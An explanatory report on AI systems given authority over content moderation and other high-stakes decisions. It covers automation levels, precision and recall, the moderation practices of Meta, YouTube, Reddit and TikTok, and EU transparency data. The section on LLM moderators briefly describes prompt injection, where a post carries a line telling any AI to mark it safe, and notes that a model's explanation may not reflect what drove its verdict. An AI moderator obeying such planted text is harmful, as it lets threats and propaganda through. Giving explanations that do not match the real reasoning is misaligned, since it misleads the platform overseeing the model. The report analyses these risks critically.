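# Giving AI systems authority over speech and other high-stakes decisions: risks and governance

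## What does it mean to give an AI system authority over a decision?

An AI system has delegated authority when a person or organisation that could have made a decision gives the system the power to make it or carry it out. Social media platforms delegate much of their content moderation, which involves deciding whether posts and accounts break the platform's rules or the law and enforcing those decisions. Welfare agencies have let software stop payments, and armed forces use software to select missiles, aircraft and sometimes people to attack.

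Some of these systems only do arithmetic. For example, a program may count an account's past offences and close the account when they reach a fixed number. Many others are classifiers, trained models that score how likely an item is to belong to a category such as hate speech. Newer systems use a large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text and can judge an item against a written rule, or an AI agent, which produces text and also takes actions through software tools, such as resetting a password.

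### The steps of one decision

On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts. According to Barrie 360's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), Meta, which owns both services, told her only that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She asked for a review, and a chatbot replied that the request had failed and the closure was permanent. She had found a record of suspicious login attempts shortly before the closure and suspected a hacker, but she never reached a person she could explain this to. She also could not tell from Meta's explanation whether a program or a person had made the first decision.

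Suppose software handled every step of a case against an online account. It would first detect a possible problem, such as a post that a classifier scores as harmful or a login from an unexpected country. It would then recommend a response, such as removing one post, suspending the account for a month or closing it permanently, and decide which response to take. To carry out the decision, it might lock the login, hide the profile and later erase the data. If the account holder appealed, it would review the case and could reverse the result.

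An organisation can hand over any one of these steps and keep the others. When a viewer flags a video, trained YouTube staff review it before the company acts, partly to protect material with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose. Software automatically removes spam and re-uploads of videos that the company has already reviewed and found in breach of its rules. People therefore both detect and decide on flagged videos, while software handles every step for spam, including removal. Re-uploads fall between these cases because the company has judged the original and the software need only recognise a copy. This gives the software modest power, but a copy inside a news report may deserve a different decision from the original, and a program that only matches files cannot detect that difference.

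The same penalty can come about in different ways. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ruled on an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta, who passed her complaints to internal teams twice. The second time, Meta banned the account permanently because of the threats. Meta also gives accounts strikes for violations. Strikes expire after a year, and at scale Meta disables accounts that reach a set number of them. By the time of the ban, this account was close to that threshold. Even if the journalist had known nobody at Meta, a few more strikes could have led the company to disable the account, perhaps without anyone considering the threats.

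A program that only counts strikes up to a threshold seems to have no authority of its own, because people chose the threshold. Anyone can write that rule down, and whoever set a bad number is responsible for it. But AI makes or prompts many of the judgements that lead to strikes. Meta has called AI "central to its content review process", according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. A classifier's rule is not written down anywhere. People chose its training examples and the score at which it acts, and training produced the rest. Its owners have therefore handed over some judgement along with the labour.

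### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

Engineers had to decide how much to hand over to machines in cockpits and control rooms long before platforms did. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. This definition is broader than delegated authority, since a spell-checker automates a function but has no power over anyone.

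Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each function, using a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank first drew up in the 1970s.

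At level 1, the person works without help. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards, it acts by itself. Afterwards, it tells the person everything at level 7, what they ask for at level 8, what it selects for them at level 9, and nothing at level 10.

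Three terms in common use today mark out regions of this scale:

- Human in the loop: nothing happens until a person approves the system's proposal (level 5).
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Level 6, with its veto window, is the clearest case.
- Fully automated action: the system acts and no person is in a position to stop it, although someone may find out later (roughly level 7 and above).

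These terms describe a person's position in the process, but not how much that person can do there. A reviewer who must approve 2,000 proposals in an eight-hour shift has a little over 14 seconds for each. She fully meets the definition of being in the loop, but if she accepts whatever the screen proposes, the machine is effectively making the decisions. A veto window has the same weakness, because a person can use it only if they can check a case before the window closes. People can also approve cases wholesale by signing off a rule or a threshold in advance, and whether to call that human control or full automation is a matter of taste.

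Parasuraman and colleagues judged a level of automation primarily by its effect on the human operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and the risks of a wrong action. They did not consider higher levels inherently better or worse. Putting effects on the operator first may suit a system whose operator is the last safeguard, but when a decision takes away someone's income or life, the consequences of error should surely come first. The model also has no stage for appeals, so anyone who applies it to bans or benefits has to add one.

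### What makes a decision high-stakes

The most obvious feature is severity, meaning how bad the outcome is if the decision is wrong. Ault compared her loss to losing belongings in a fire, and people who had lost accounts told the Oversight Board that it had damaged their social lives, mental health and finances. Failing to act can also cause severe harm. The Board found that Meta's delay in reviewing the bullseye posts had exposed the journalist to intolerable risk for a prolonged period, so a platform cannot make its decisions safe simply by making fewer of them.

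A penalty's reversibility is separate from its severity. A platform can fully restore a suspended account, but not once it has erased the account's data. CBS News quoted a notice from Meta telling a Maryland family that all the account's information would be permanently deleted and that they could not request another review. Reversibility is often a design choice. The Board found that Instagram has no temporary suspension for policy violations. It can bar an account from live broadcasting for a set time, and the next step is permanent closure. The account in the bullseye case had received ten such restrictions, seven of them for 30 days, and its owner could keep posting throughout. The Board suggested a read-only period as an intermediate penalty.

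YouTube is testing another way to soften a ban, giving certain channels that face termination for spam 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos (Oberoi, 2026, *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*). Owners can also delete all their videos and keep their subscribers, channel handle and monetization status.

A decision affects more people than the person named in it. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* gives the example of the animator Nani Josh, whose channel YouTube terminated in November 2025. The channel's 650,000 subscribers lost it too.

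The time available limits how much anyone can check a decision. A crew defending a ship against an incoming missile may have seconds. Most decisions about speech allow far longer, and a platform that acts within seconds has usually chosen to because of volume or cost. YouTube announced that from March 2025 some videos would get an additional check for advertising, possibly by a person, which could delay decisions on monetization by up to 24 hours. The company accepted the delay for the sake of accuracy. When there is a credible threat of violence, however, each hour of checking leaves people at risk for longer.

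The last feature is the chance to contest the decision. To do that, a person needs to know the reason for it, have somewhere to send an objection, and reach someone or something that can change the result. Ault got no usable reason. She did get an answer to her request for a review, yet TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'* describes the same episode as an AI closing her case without letting her appeal. From the outside, an empty review looks much the same as no review. The chance to contest also affects how useful reversibility is in practice, because a reversible mistake stays in place if nobody can bring it to attention.

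A decision that scores low on severity can still be high-stakes if a system makes it often enough. Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations* reports 12 million terminations in 2025, or about 33,000 a day. YouTube allows one appeal per channel and did not say how many terminations it overturns, so the share of mistakes is unknown. Many of the channels were presumably spam, but if one termination in a hundred were wrong, 120,000 channels would have been terminated by mistake, and one in a thousand would mean 12,000.

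Repetition is also worse than the multiplication suggests, for two reasons. A thousand human moderators make somewhat different mistakes, whereas a single model tends to make the same mistake each time the same kind of post comes up, so its errors fall repeatedly on the same group, such as speakers of one dialect. Small decisions also accumulate. A first strike on Meta's services usually brings only a warning, but Meta closes an account that gets enough strikes within a year.

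### Counting the errors

Suppose 10 out of 100 posts break the rules, and a classifier removes 8 of those 10 along with 4 harmless posts. The 4 harmless posts are false positives, items wrongly judged to break a rule. The 2 violations still online are false negatives, violations that the system missed.

Precision is the share of the items a system acts on that are violations, here 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of all violations that the system finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to either. The classifier classified 94 of the 100 posts correctly, but a system that removed nothing would have got 90 right.

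The owner can trade precision against recall by changing the score at which the system acts. If there are 10 violations, a stricter setting might remove only 5 posts, all of them violations, for a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent. A looser setting might remove 20 posts, including all 10 violations, for a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. The right setting can't be found by calculation alone, because it depends on whether a wrongful removal or a missed violation does more harm. Whoever chooses the score makes that value judgement.

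Precision also depends on how common violations are, which often surprises people. If the same classifier screens 10,000 posts of which only 10 are violations, it still finds 8 of them. It also wrongly flags harmless posts at the same rate as before, 4 in every 90, which now comes to 444. Precision falls from 67 per cent to under 2. The most serious offences tend to be rare, so accusations of them can be a classifier's least reliable results, unless its owner requires a much higher score before acting on them.

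### Five decisions compared

The table compares five decisions. Each row gives a common arrangement, though practice varies between organisations and countries. The last row includes the disputed case of autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

| Decision | Steps delegated | Severity of an error | Reversibility | People affected | Time available | Chance to contest |
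|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam removal | Detecting to carrying out; sometimes the appeal | Low for one post | High: the platform can restore the post | Few per post, millions in total | Long for one post, short at full volume | Appeal to the platform |
| Permanent account ban | Detecting, and often deciding and carrying out; sometimes the appeal | Moderate to high: contacts, records, income | High until the platform erases the data | The holder and any followers | Usually days; less where there is a threat | Often a single appeal |
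| Benefit cut | Detecting and recommending; in some schemes deciding and carrying out | High: food, rent, debt | Partial: an agency can repay money but cannot undo an eviction | A household, or thousands where a rule is faulty | Usually weeks | Internal review, then a tribunal or court |
| Missile defence | Detecting and recommending; in automatic modes also deciding and firing, with a person on the loop | Extreme both ways: a missed missile, or a friendly aircraft shot down | None | A crew, a base or a city | Seconds to minutes | None before the act |
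| Choice of a human target | Detecting and recommending; with an autonomous weapon also deciding and attacking | Death | None | The target and anyone nearby | Seconds to days | None for the target; at most an inquiry afterwards |

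## How do platforms let automated systems decide what people may say?

A large platform runs each post through a series of checks, usually cheapest first. A program compares the post with files the company has already banned, a classifier scores it, and any post these steps don't settle goes to a person or, increasingly, to an LLM. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms. People mostly review edge cases and appeals, or label data to train the next model.

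### The path of one post

Suppose a man posts a still from an extremist group's recruitment video with the caption "This is how they got my cousin". The platform bans the group's propaganda but lets people share it to condemn it. His post follows the rules, although it looks a lot like a violation.

The first check is matching. For each image or video it has already found to break its rules, the platform stores a hash, a short string of digits computed from the file, in a database. It then computes the hash of every new upload and looks for it there. With the simplest kind of hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. Platforms can avoid this problem by using perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone crops or shrinks a picture, and treating two files as copies if their hashes differ by less than a set amount. Matching is fast and generally identifies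 copies correctly, but it can't detect anything new, such as the group's latest video, and it ignores captions. The still image in the man's post matches one in the database, so if a match is enough for removal, the platform removes his post at this point.

Suppose instead that the platform treats the match as a warning sign and then examines the text. The oldest text filters are lists of banned words and phrases. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, credit these lists with one strength: a moderator can always point to the word that triggered a removal. But a list ignores context. One slur for transgender people, for example, is also mechanics' slang for a car's transmission. People can also get a banned word past the filter by misspelling it. The caption about the cousin contains no banned word, so it passes.

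Next, a classifier scores the post. It has learned from posts that people labelled as violations or as harmless, so it can detect combinations that no list contains. Keydar and colleagues give the example of "global bankers" appearing alongside certain stereotypes, which often signals antisemitism even though each word is innocent. Because a classifier detects resemblance to its training examples, it often fails on sarcasm, satire and new code words. If few of those examples were warnings from relatives, it may score the man's post much like a recruiter's.

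The score has no effect until the company attaches actions to it. Suppose the platform removes posts that score above 0.95, sends those between 0.80 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and shows those between 0.60 and 0.80 to fewer people. The man's post scores 0.88 and joins the review queue. That score is a probability only if the company has checked that about 88 in every 100 posts with the same score break the rule. If the reviewers fall behind, the company can reduce their workload by lowering the removal threshold to 0.85, and the post comes down although nobody has changed the rule or looked at the caption. Reduced reach is the hardest of these outcomes for a user to notice because the post stays up.

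In newer systems, an LLM may replace the reviewer and judge the post against the written policy. Neumann and colleagues mention two models built for this. Meta's Llama Guard labels text safe or unsafe based on a list of harm categories, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies the developer's own policy and returns a decision with an explanation.

An LLM is more likely than a classifier to judge the man's post correctly. It was trained on far more language than a classifier's labelled examples contain, so it may recognize the caption as a warning and apply the exception without having seen a similar case. For the same reason, it can often tell when people are using a slur about their own group.

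The model still has only the information it is given, so it cannot find out whether the cousin exists, or whether the man praised the group last week, unless the platform supplies his earlier posts. It may also invent a detail and judge the post on that. A recruiter can try to manipulate it by adding a line to a post that tells any AI system to mark the post safe, a trick called prompt injection. Keydar and colleagues also warn that the model's explanation gives only an impression of explainability, because the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

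### When the policy becomes a prompt

To make a classifier allow propaganda that people share as a warning, the platform would have to collect examples of such posts, pay people to label them, and retrain the model. With an LLM, an employee can make the same change by adding "or to warn others" to the policy. This approach is called policy-as-prompt because the moderation policy serves as the prompt, the written instruction that the model receives. In principle, it lets a platform respond to a new slur or a new law in minutes.

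Neumann and colleagues expect the pace to depend on how long specialists take to draft and test the new wording. A hurried platform could skip the test, which would be risky because a phrase that fixes one kind of case can change the verdict in others. For example, the phrase "or to warn others" might also protect a recruiter who writes "Warning: they don't want you to see this".

The platform's policy is also only one of several layers of instruction. The developer of the underlying model has already given it instructions, and these take priority over anything a customer adds. A forum for military medics could write a rule allowing graphic descriptions of wounds and find that the model still marks them unsafe. Neumann and colleagues conclude that someone who seems to be writing hard rules is adding one more instruction to a hierarchy, where it may conflict with the others.

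Even without such a conflict, the model has to interpret the words. Keydar and colleagues, legal scholars and a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, explain this difficulty using the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, settles the result in advance, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves the result to whoever applies it. Facebook had no clear content policy when it started in 2004. Its later hate speech policy began as loose standards and moved towards specific rules, at least until 2025.

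Keydar and colleagues argue that LLMs move enforcement back toward case-by-case judgment. A model weighs the context of each post even when its instructions take the form of a rule, so power moves from the people who drafted the policy to the system that applies it. They call the result "rules by the millions", meaning that the model in effect applies a vast number of rules, each fitted to particular circumstances. A company could train its model to follow the policy's text literally, but it would then lose the sensitivity to context that made an LLM attractive.

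Vaguer prompts leave more of the decision to the model. Keydar and colleagues discuss a simplified prompt from online tutorials that tells a model to look for hate speech without defining it. Any developer who copied that prompt would leave the definition to whatever the model had absorbed in training. Platforms' real instructions are presumably far more detailed, so the example illustrates the problem without showing how large it is at a company like Meta.

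A flexible standard helps the man with the cousin, since the platform might have removed his post under a rigid rule. But a user who reads the published rule carefully can no longer be sure how the platform will apply it. Human moderators also depart from the written text, so the LLM shouldn't be compared with a perfect rule-follower. However, moderators also discuss hard cases and help policy specialists test and adjust their guidelines. Neumann and colleagues see that exchange as part of how a policy gets its meaning, and they worry that a single prompt written for a machine will replace it.

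### Who interprets a community's rules

Neumann and colleagues are most concerned about communities that govern themselves, where volunteers write, debate and enforce the rules. If a model does the enforcing, the volunteers get less practice in judging cases and lose some of the knowledge that made their rules sensible. They may start rewriting the rules in whatever form the model handles best. Some may keep the prompt secret so that troublemakers cannot work around it, which would also hide the instructions from ordinary members. Neumann and colleagues conclude that LLMs should only assist human decisions. They reason from earlier research and do not measure any of these effects in a working community, so the strength of the effects is still unknown.

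Reddit is now trying AI moderation on a large scale. Volunteer moderators run its communities, called subreddits, and for years they have used Automod, a tool that looks for particular words and patterns. Automod's possible successor, Rules Hub, uses LLMs to judge whether a post or comment violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*).

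The moderators write the rules and choose what happens when the model finds a violation. The system can send the post to their queue for a decision, filter it, or remove it automatically without a moderator's review. Moderators can test a rule on old posts before they switch it on, and afterwards they can inspect logs to see why the system acted.

By August 2026, moderators from more than 700 communities had tried Rules Hub. Reddit had made it available to new subreddits and planned a wider release later that year. However, Reddit said Rules Hub was not ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities.

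This design partly addresses the worry that communities will lose their say. The volunteers control the wording of their rules and decide how much power to give the system, and they can test it on old posts to catch misreadings before anyone is affected. But they don't control the model that interprets the intent of those rules. Tired subreddit moderators with a long queue also have an obvious reason to choose automatic removal, even if they began by asking the system only to flag posts.

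### Meta's plan and its condition

Meta makes that choice for everyone on Facebook and Instagram. Its software has long done most of the searching for hate speech. According to the company's own figures, cited by Keydar and colleagues, AI proactively detected 24 per cent of the hate speech Facebook removed in 2017 and 94.7 per cent by November 2020. These figures cover only detection, and a person could still have made the decision in many of those cases.

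In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would enforce its rules less proactively and rely more on user reports. But by May, Meta was testing LLMs trained on its rulebook, the Community Standards, and was already using them to take some posts out of the queues for human review.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) states that the company will not move to what it calls AI-first enforcement until a system has "consistently performed better" than the existing ones in every test Meta runs. Meta compares a system's verdicts with those of its most experienced reviewers before letting the system make real decisions, and it monitors accuracy after deployment.

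This condition is demanding on its face, since a model that failed a single test would have to wait, but Meta designs and runs the tests and decides when a model has passed. Meta says that every model must meet specific accuracy benchmarks, but its announcement does not give them, so nobody outside the company can check whether a given system met them. Models are also compared with Meta's existing methods, so the standard is low where those methods are poor. A system can also do better overall while doing worse in one language or on one kind of post, and whether the condition rules that out depends on how finely Meta divides its tests.

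Meta says that people will continue to write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the highest-stakes decisions, including reports to law enforcement and final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts. Jasmine Ault appealed six months after Meta made that commitment. Only a chatbot replied to her, though a person may have decided her appeal.

The rollout may also have gone further than the March announcement suggested. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a June 2026 Financial Times report that LLMs replaced roughly half of all human review requests in 2025. Meta planned to raise the share above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of 2026. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) draws on the same report and gives the same figure for replaced requests, but doesn't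 tie it to 2025. If the 2025 date is right, Meta had handed over half of this work before it publicly promised to wait for consistently better results, although it may have applied a similar test privately.

The one-half figure is a share of the requests that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers. It would not include posts that software had already removed without sending them for review, so the automated share of all Meta's decisions could be well above one half. The 90 per cent figure is a plan and covers only certain types of content.

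Meta says its own tests show that the models make fewer mistakes than people. An insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. According to heise online, critics inside the company also complained that it lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies. If the critics are right about the measures, Meta could not know whether it had met the March condition.

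The models learned partly from past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals. As people decide fewer cases, later models will have fewer new human decisions to learn from. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and has told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models can interpret the same policy differently, so such a switch may change what users can post even if the published rules stay the same.

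### What the European records contain

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and to file a copy in a public database, which makes it possible to study several companies at once. Platforms also publish periodic reports with totals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630.27 million statements that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025 with the companies' reports for the same months, which should describe the same activity.

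| Platform | In the EU database | In the company's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 237.2 million statements, none marked fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| TikTok | 169.3 million statements, 91 per cent fully automated | A similar automated share, but many more actions |
| Pinterest | 169.1 million statements; in 99 per cent, people detected the content and the decision was partly automated | A very high share of fully automated actions |
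| YouTube | 51.9 million statements, only 0.17 million of them for action on its own initiative against users' content | About 30 million such actions, with a much larger automated share |
| X | 0.2 million statements, almost all marked as free of automation | 20.9 million actions on its own initiative, none of which appear in the database |

Some of these differences between platforms must be real, but the labels are too unreliable to rank the companies. X labelled nearly all its statements as manual even though it had acted on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Pinterest has given two nearly opposite accounts of its own moderation.

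The mismatch in Meta's reports may come from different readings of "partly automated". When Trujillo and colleagues combined partly and fully automated decisions, the gap between Facebook's two reports became fairly small, though Instagram's was larger. If a person bans a video once and software then removes ten thousand copies, one employee filling in a form could reasonably call those removals fully automated, while another could call them partly automated because a person made the original judgement. Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell whether this happened, or which of Meta's reports is more accurate. The cause could equally be an error or a different method of counting.

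The database is clearer about whose rules the platforms enforce. On Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok, more than 99 per cent of the statements concerned action the company took on its own initiative for a breach of its own terms. In the great majority of these cases, the platform wrote the rule, found the post and imposed the penalty, although the figure partly reflects how breaches are recorded. Pinterest records content that breaks both the law and its terms as a breach of its terms.

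TikTok's figures on automation are the most consistent. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok's own EU report for the same six months put the share of violating content handled without human review at 93.8 per cent, close to the 91 per cent in the database. The worldwide share has since risen. According to IT-Online, TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, and automated systems took down 178 million of them, or 97 per cent. The share in the previous quarter was 87 per cent. That is a large rise for three months, and part of it could come from a change in how TikTok counts.

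### Why platforms automate

Those 184 million videos were about 0.5 per cent of the quarter's uploads, which implies some 37 billion uploads in total, or around 400 million a day. If reviewers spent ten seconds on each, checking one day's uploads would take more than 140,000 eight-hour shifts. No platform employs that many reviewers, so in practice either software checks everything or people check a small selection, usually whatever other users have reported.

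Harmful posts also spread while platforms wait for those reports. ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos* reports that, worldwide in the same quarter, 99.3 per cent of TikTok's removals were proactive and 94.4 per cent came within 24 hours. Meta argues that AI can also catch patterns a reviewer would miss. In one of its tests, an AI system stopped an account takeover by connecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would have looked harmless to a person. Meta also considers software better suited than people to keeping up with scammers and drug sellers, who constantly change their tactics.

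Language is another reason to use automated systems. Meta previously covered around 80 languages and says that its newer systems cover those spoken by 98 per cent of people online. For someone facing threats in a language that no moderator at the company reads, even a mediocre model could be an improvement. But a system that covers a language may not moderate it well, and Neumann and colleagues note that LLMs perform worse on text in languages other than English. Platforms are supposed to report the accuracy of their automated systems for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram did so for all of them. X reported on seven and Pinterest on none.

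The companies say less about money. According to the Financial Times report, Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, and informants said the savings would help pay for its investment in AI. Meta disputes this and says its aim is better quality. It could have both motives, and the effect on contractors is the same either way. External contractors have been the first to lose work, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that have supplied Meta with human moderators.

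Many of those jobs seriously harmed the people who held them, which is perhaps the best reason to automate the work even where people would judge somewhat better. *The Repost* (2026), from Australia's RMIT University, reports that 140 former moderators at one consultancy were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. At another, some moderators became addicted to graphic content or drifted towards the extreme views they read every day. Meta agreed to provide counselling in a 2020 legal settlement. It also lets reviewers blur images and remove their colour, although a recent Australian study questioned how well these techniques work. Meta now lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks it wants AI to take over.

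Some people still have to do distressing work to train and test the automated models. Annotators for OpenAI's ChatGPT have had to classify disturbing images and text, and a man who tested safety guardrails for Meta described spending "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile".

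## How often are automated decisions about speech wrong?

Meta estimates that about one in ten of the posts it removes from Facebook and Instagram should have stayed up. That estimate covers decisions by both people and software, and people working for Meta checked the sample behind it. Outside groups report far higher error rates, but their figures come from cases that users chose to dispute. None of these figures measures the error rate of automated decisions alone.

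### Why a small error rate can make most removals wrong

Suppose the users of a platform publish 100 million posts, and 0.5 per cent of them, or 500,000, break the rules. A classifier with a recall of 90 per cent removes 450,000 of these and misses 50,000. If it has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also removes 1 in every 100 of the 99.5 million posts that break no rule, or 995,000 posts.

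The classifier has removed 1,445,000 posts, and only 450,000 of them were violations. Its precision is about 31 per cent. Roughly seven in ten of the removed posts broke no rule, even though the classifier judges 99 out of 100 lawful posts correctly. The general formula, in which prevalence means the share of all posts that break the rules, is:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

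Even if the classifier caught every violation, its precision would rise only to 33 per cent. To reach 95 per cent precision at its original recall, it could wrongly remove no more than about 23,700 posts, a false positive rate of about 0.024 per cent, or one lawful post in 4,200.

A rate that low is also hard to verify. A company that tested the classifier on 1,000 lawful posts would most likely see no mistakes, whether the true rate was 0.024 per cent or twice that. It would need tens of thousands of lawful posts to tell these rates apart with any confidence, and far more to check each language and each rule separately.

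### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

Meta first published figures for precision, the share of its removals that were correct, in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram. Users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter. Meta removed less than 1 per cent of all content, and less than 0.1 per cent of all content by mistake.

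The last figure implies a false positive rate of at most about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the rate in the example. This is the chance that an ordinary post will be wrongly removed, while the one in ten is the chance that a post already removed was taken down by mistake. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion pieces of content.

Precision has changed little on Facebook since then and has improved on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of June 2026. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period" at the end of 2025. Meta did not give the dates or the number of posts affected.

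To estimate precision, Meta has people label samples of the content it has acted on as violating or not. A second person may check the label, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta's *Precision* (2025), which explains the method, says the figure covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions. The samples include several languages, which Meta does not name. They also mix decisions by software with decisions by reviewers, so the result doesn't show which makes more mistakes.

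Any audit of this kind can also miss errors that the auditors share with the system they are checking. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from inside Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that the people who measure quality use the same rulebook, training and tools as the system they are measuring. If everyone misreads a rule in the same way, the audit counts the resulting mistakes as correct decisions.

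### Fewer removals and missed violations

A platform can also raise its precision by removing only the most blatant violations, but this lowers its recall. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* raises this objection to Meta's figures. Meta chose to enforce its rules less proactively in 2025, and by the site's reading of the company's charts, proactive action against bullying and harassment fell by 20 per cent over three quarters.

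*New ADL report reveals* (Israel National News, 2026) describes a test of Instagram's moderation by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In January and February 2026, ADL researchers used the ordinary reporting tool to report 150 accounts and 103 posts that they considered violations. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, about 7.5 per cent of the total. In 20 cases it replied that it did not have the capacity to review the report. This is a poor response to reports from professional extremism researchers, but it does not estimate Instagram's recall, because the ADL picked the items and decided for itself that they broke the rules.

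Meta responds to the objection by saying that prevalence has held steady for most kinds of violation. It measures prevalence by sampling what people see on its services and labelling the content that breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content became more common on both services, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

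These figures are useful, but they depend on who does the labelling. When prevalence rose for several kinds of content in 2025, Meta attributed most of the increase to changes in how it trained its reviewers. In March 2026, Meta said it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that later reports would reflect this. If similar models remove violations and help count those that remain, violations missed at both stages will go uncounted and the platform will seem cleaner than it is.

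### "13 percent fewer mistakes"

Meta makes a stronger claim for its newest systems, telling the Guardian in November 2026 that they make on average 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10 per cent more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces the statement. Meta said the figures came from its latest tests, but The Decoder had reported the same two figures in June, so the tests were probably at least five months old.

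If the claim is right, it is a serious argument for automation, because a platform that kept its human reviewers would remove more lawful posts and leave up more threats and scams. But Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, found no independent verification and no description of how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

The definition of a mistake matters most. Suppose people and the new system each judge the same posts, 1,000 of which are violations, and Meta counts both wrongful removals and missed violations as mistakes. The results could look like this:

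| | Violations removed | Violations missed | Lawful posts removed | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| New system | 880 | 120 | 71 | 191 |

The system finds 10 per cent more violations and makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes, yet it removes more than three times as many lawful posts. If Meta counts only wrongful removals as mistakes, they would instead fall from 20 to about 17. The phrase "when enforcing against violating content" fits this reading better but does not rule out the other.

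The 13 per cent could refer to the experienced reviewers against whom Meta tests new systems, or to contractors working quickly through a queue. Beating the experienced reviewers would be a much greater achievement.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of content. In March, Meta said that in early tests its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. If the 13 per cent were an average over ten equally common kinds of violation, and solicitation improved by 60 per cent, the other nine would have improved by less than 8 per cent on average, and some could have got worse. Meta's other published successes concern scams, fake shops and the impersonation of celebrities, where a system can often check a fact such as a web address, unlike in satire and political speech.

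A lower error rate doesn't guarantee that fewer people will suffer from errors, because the number of decisions may rise. Suppose reviewers decide 100 million cases with an error rate of 10 per cent, making 10 million mistakes. A system that makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes per decision has an error rate of 8.7 per cent. If it is cheap enough for the company to decide 300 million cases, it makes 26.1 million mistakes, 2.6 times as many. The larger total is not necessarily a worse outcome, since some of the extra decisions would catch harmful posts that nobody would otherwise have reviewed. There is also no evidence that Meta's decisions have tripled.

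### What employees and campaigners report

Meta employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian in the same month gave a different account. They said that the AI systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Cuts had left "skeleton teams", some about half their former size. One employee said, "It's been really a mess", and added that teams they had tried to contact about a problem no longer existed.

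These accounts and Meta's test results could both be accurate. Employees mostly hear about the decisions that went wrong, not the millions that went right, so they can't reliably estimate an error rate. But they can spot a type of mistake that a test missed, or see that nobody is left to fix it. According to Infobae, they also say that AI acts much faster than a person, so each fault affects more users before anyone stops it.

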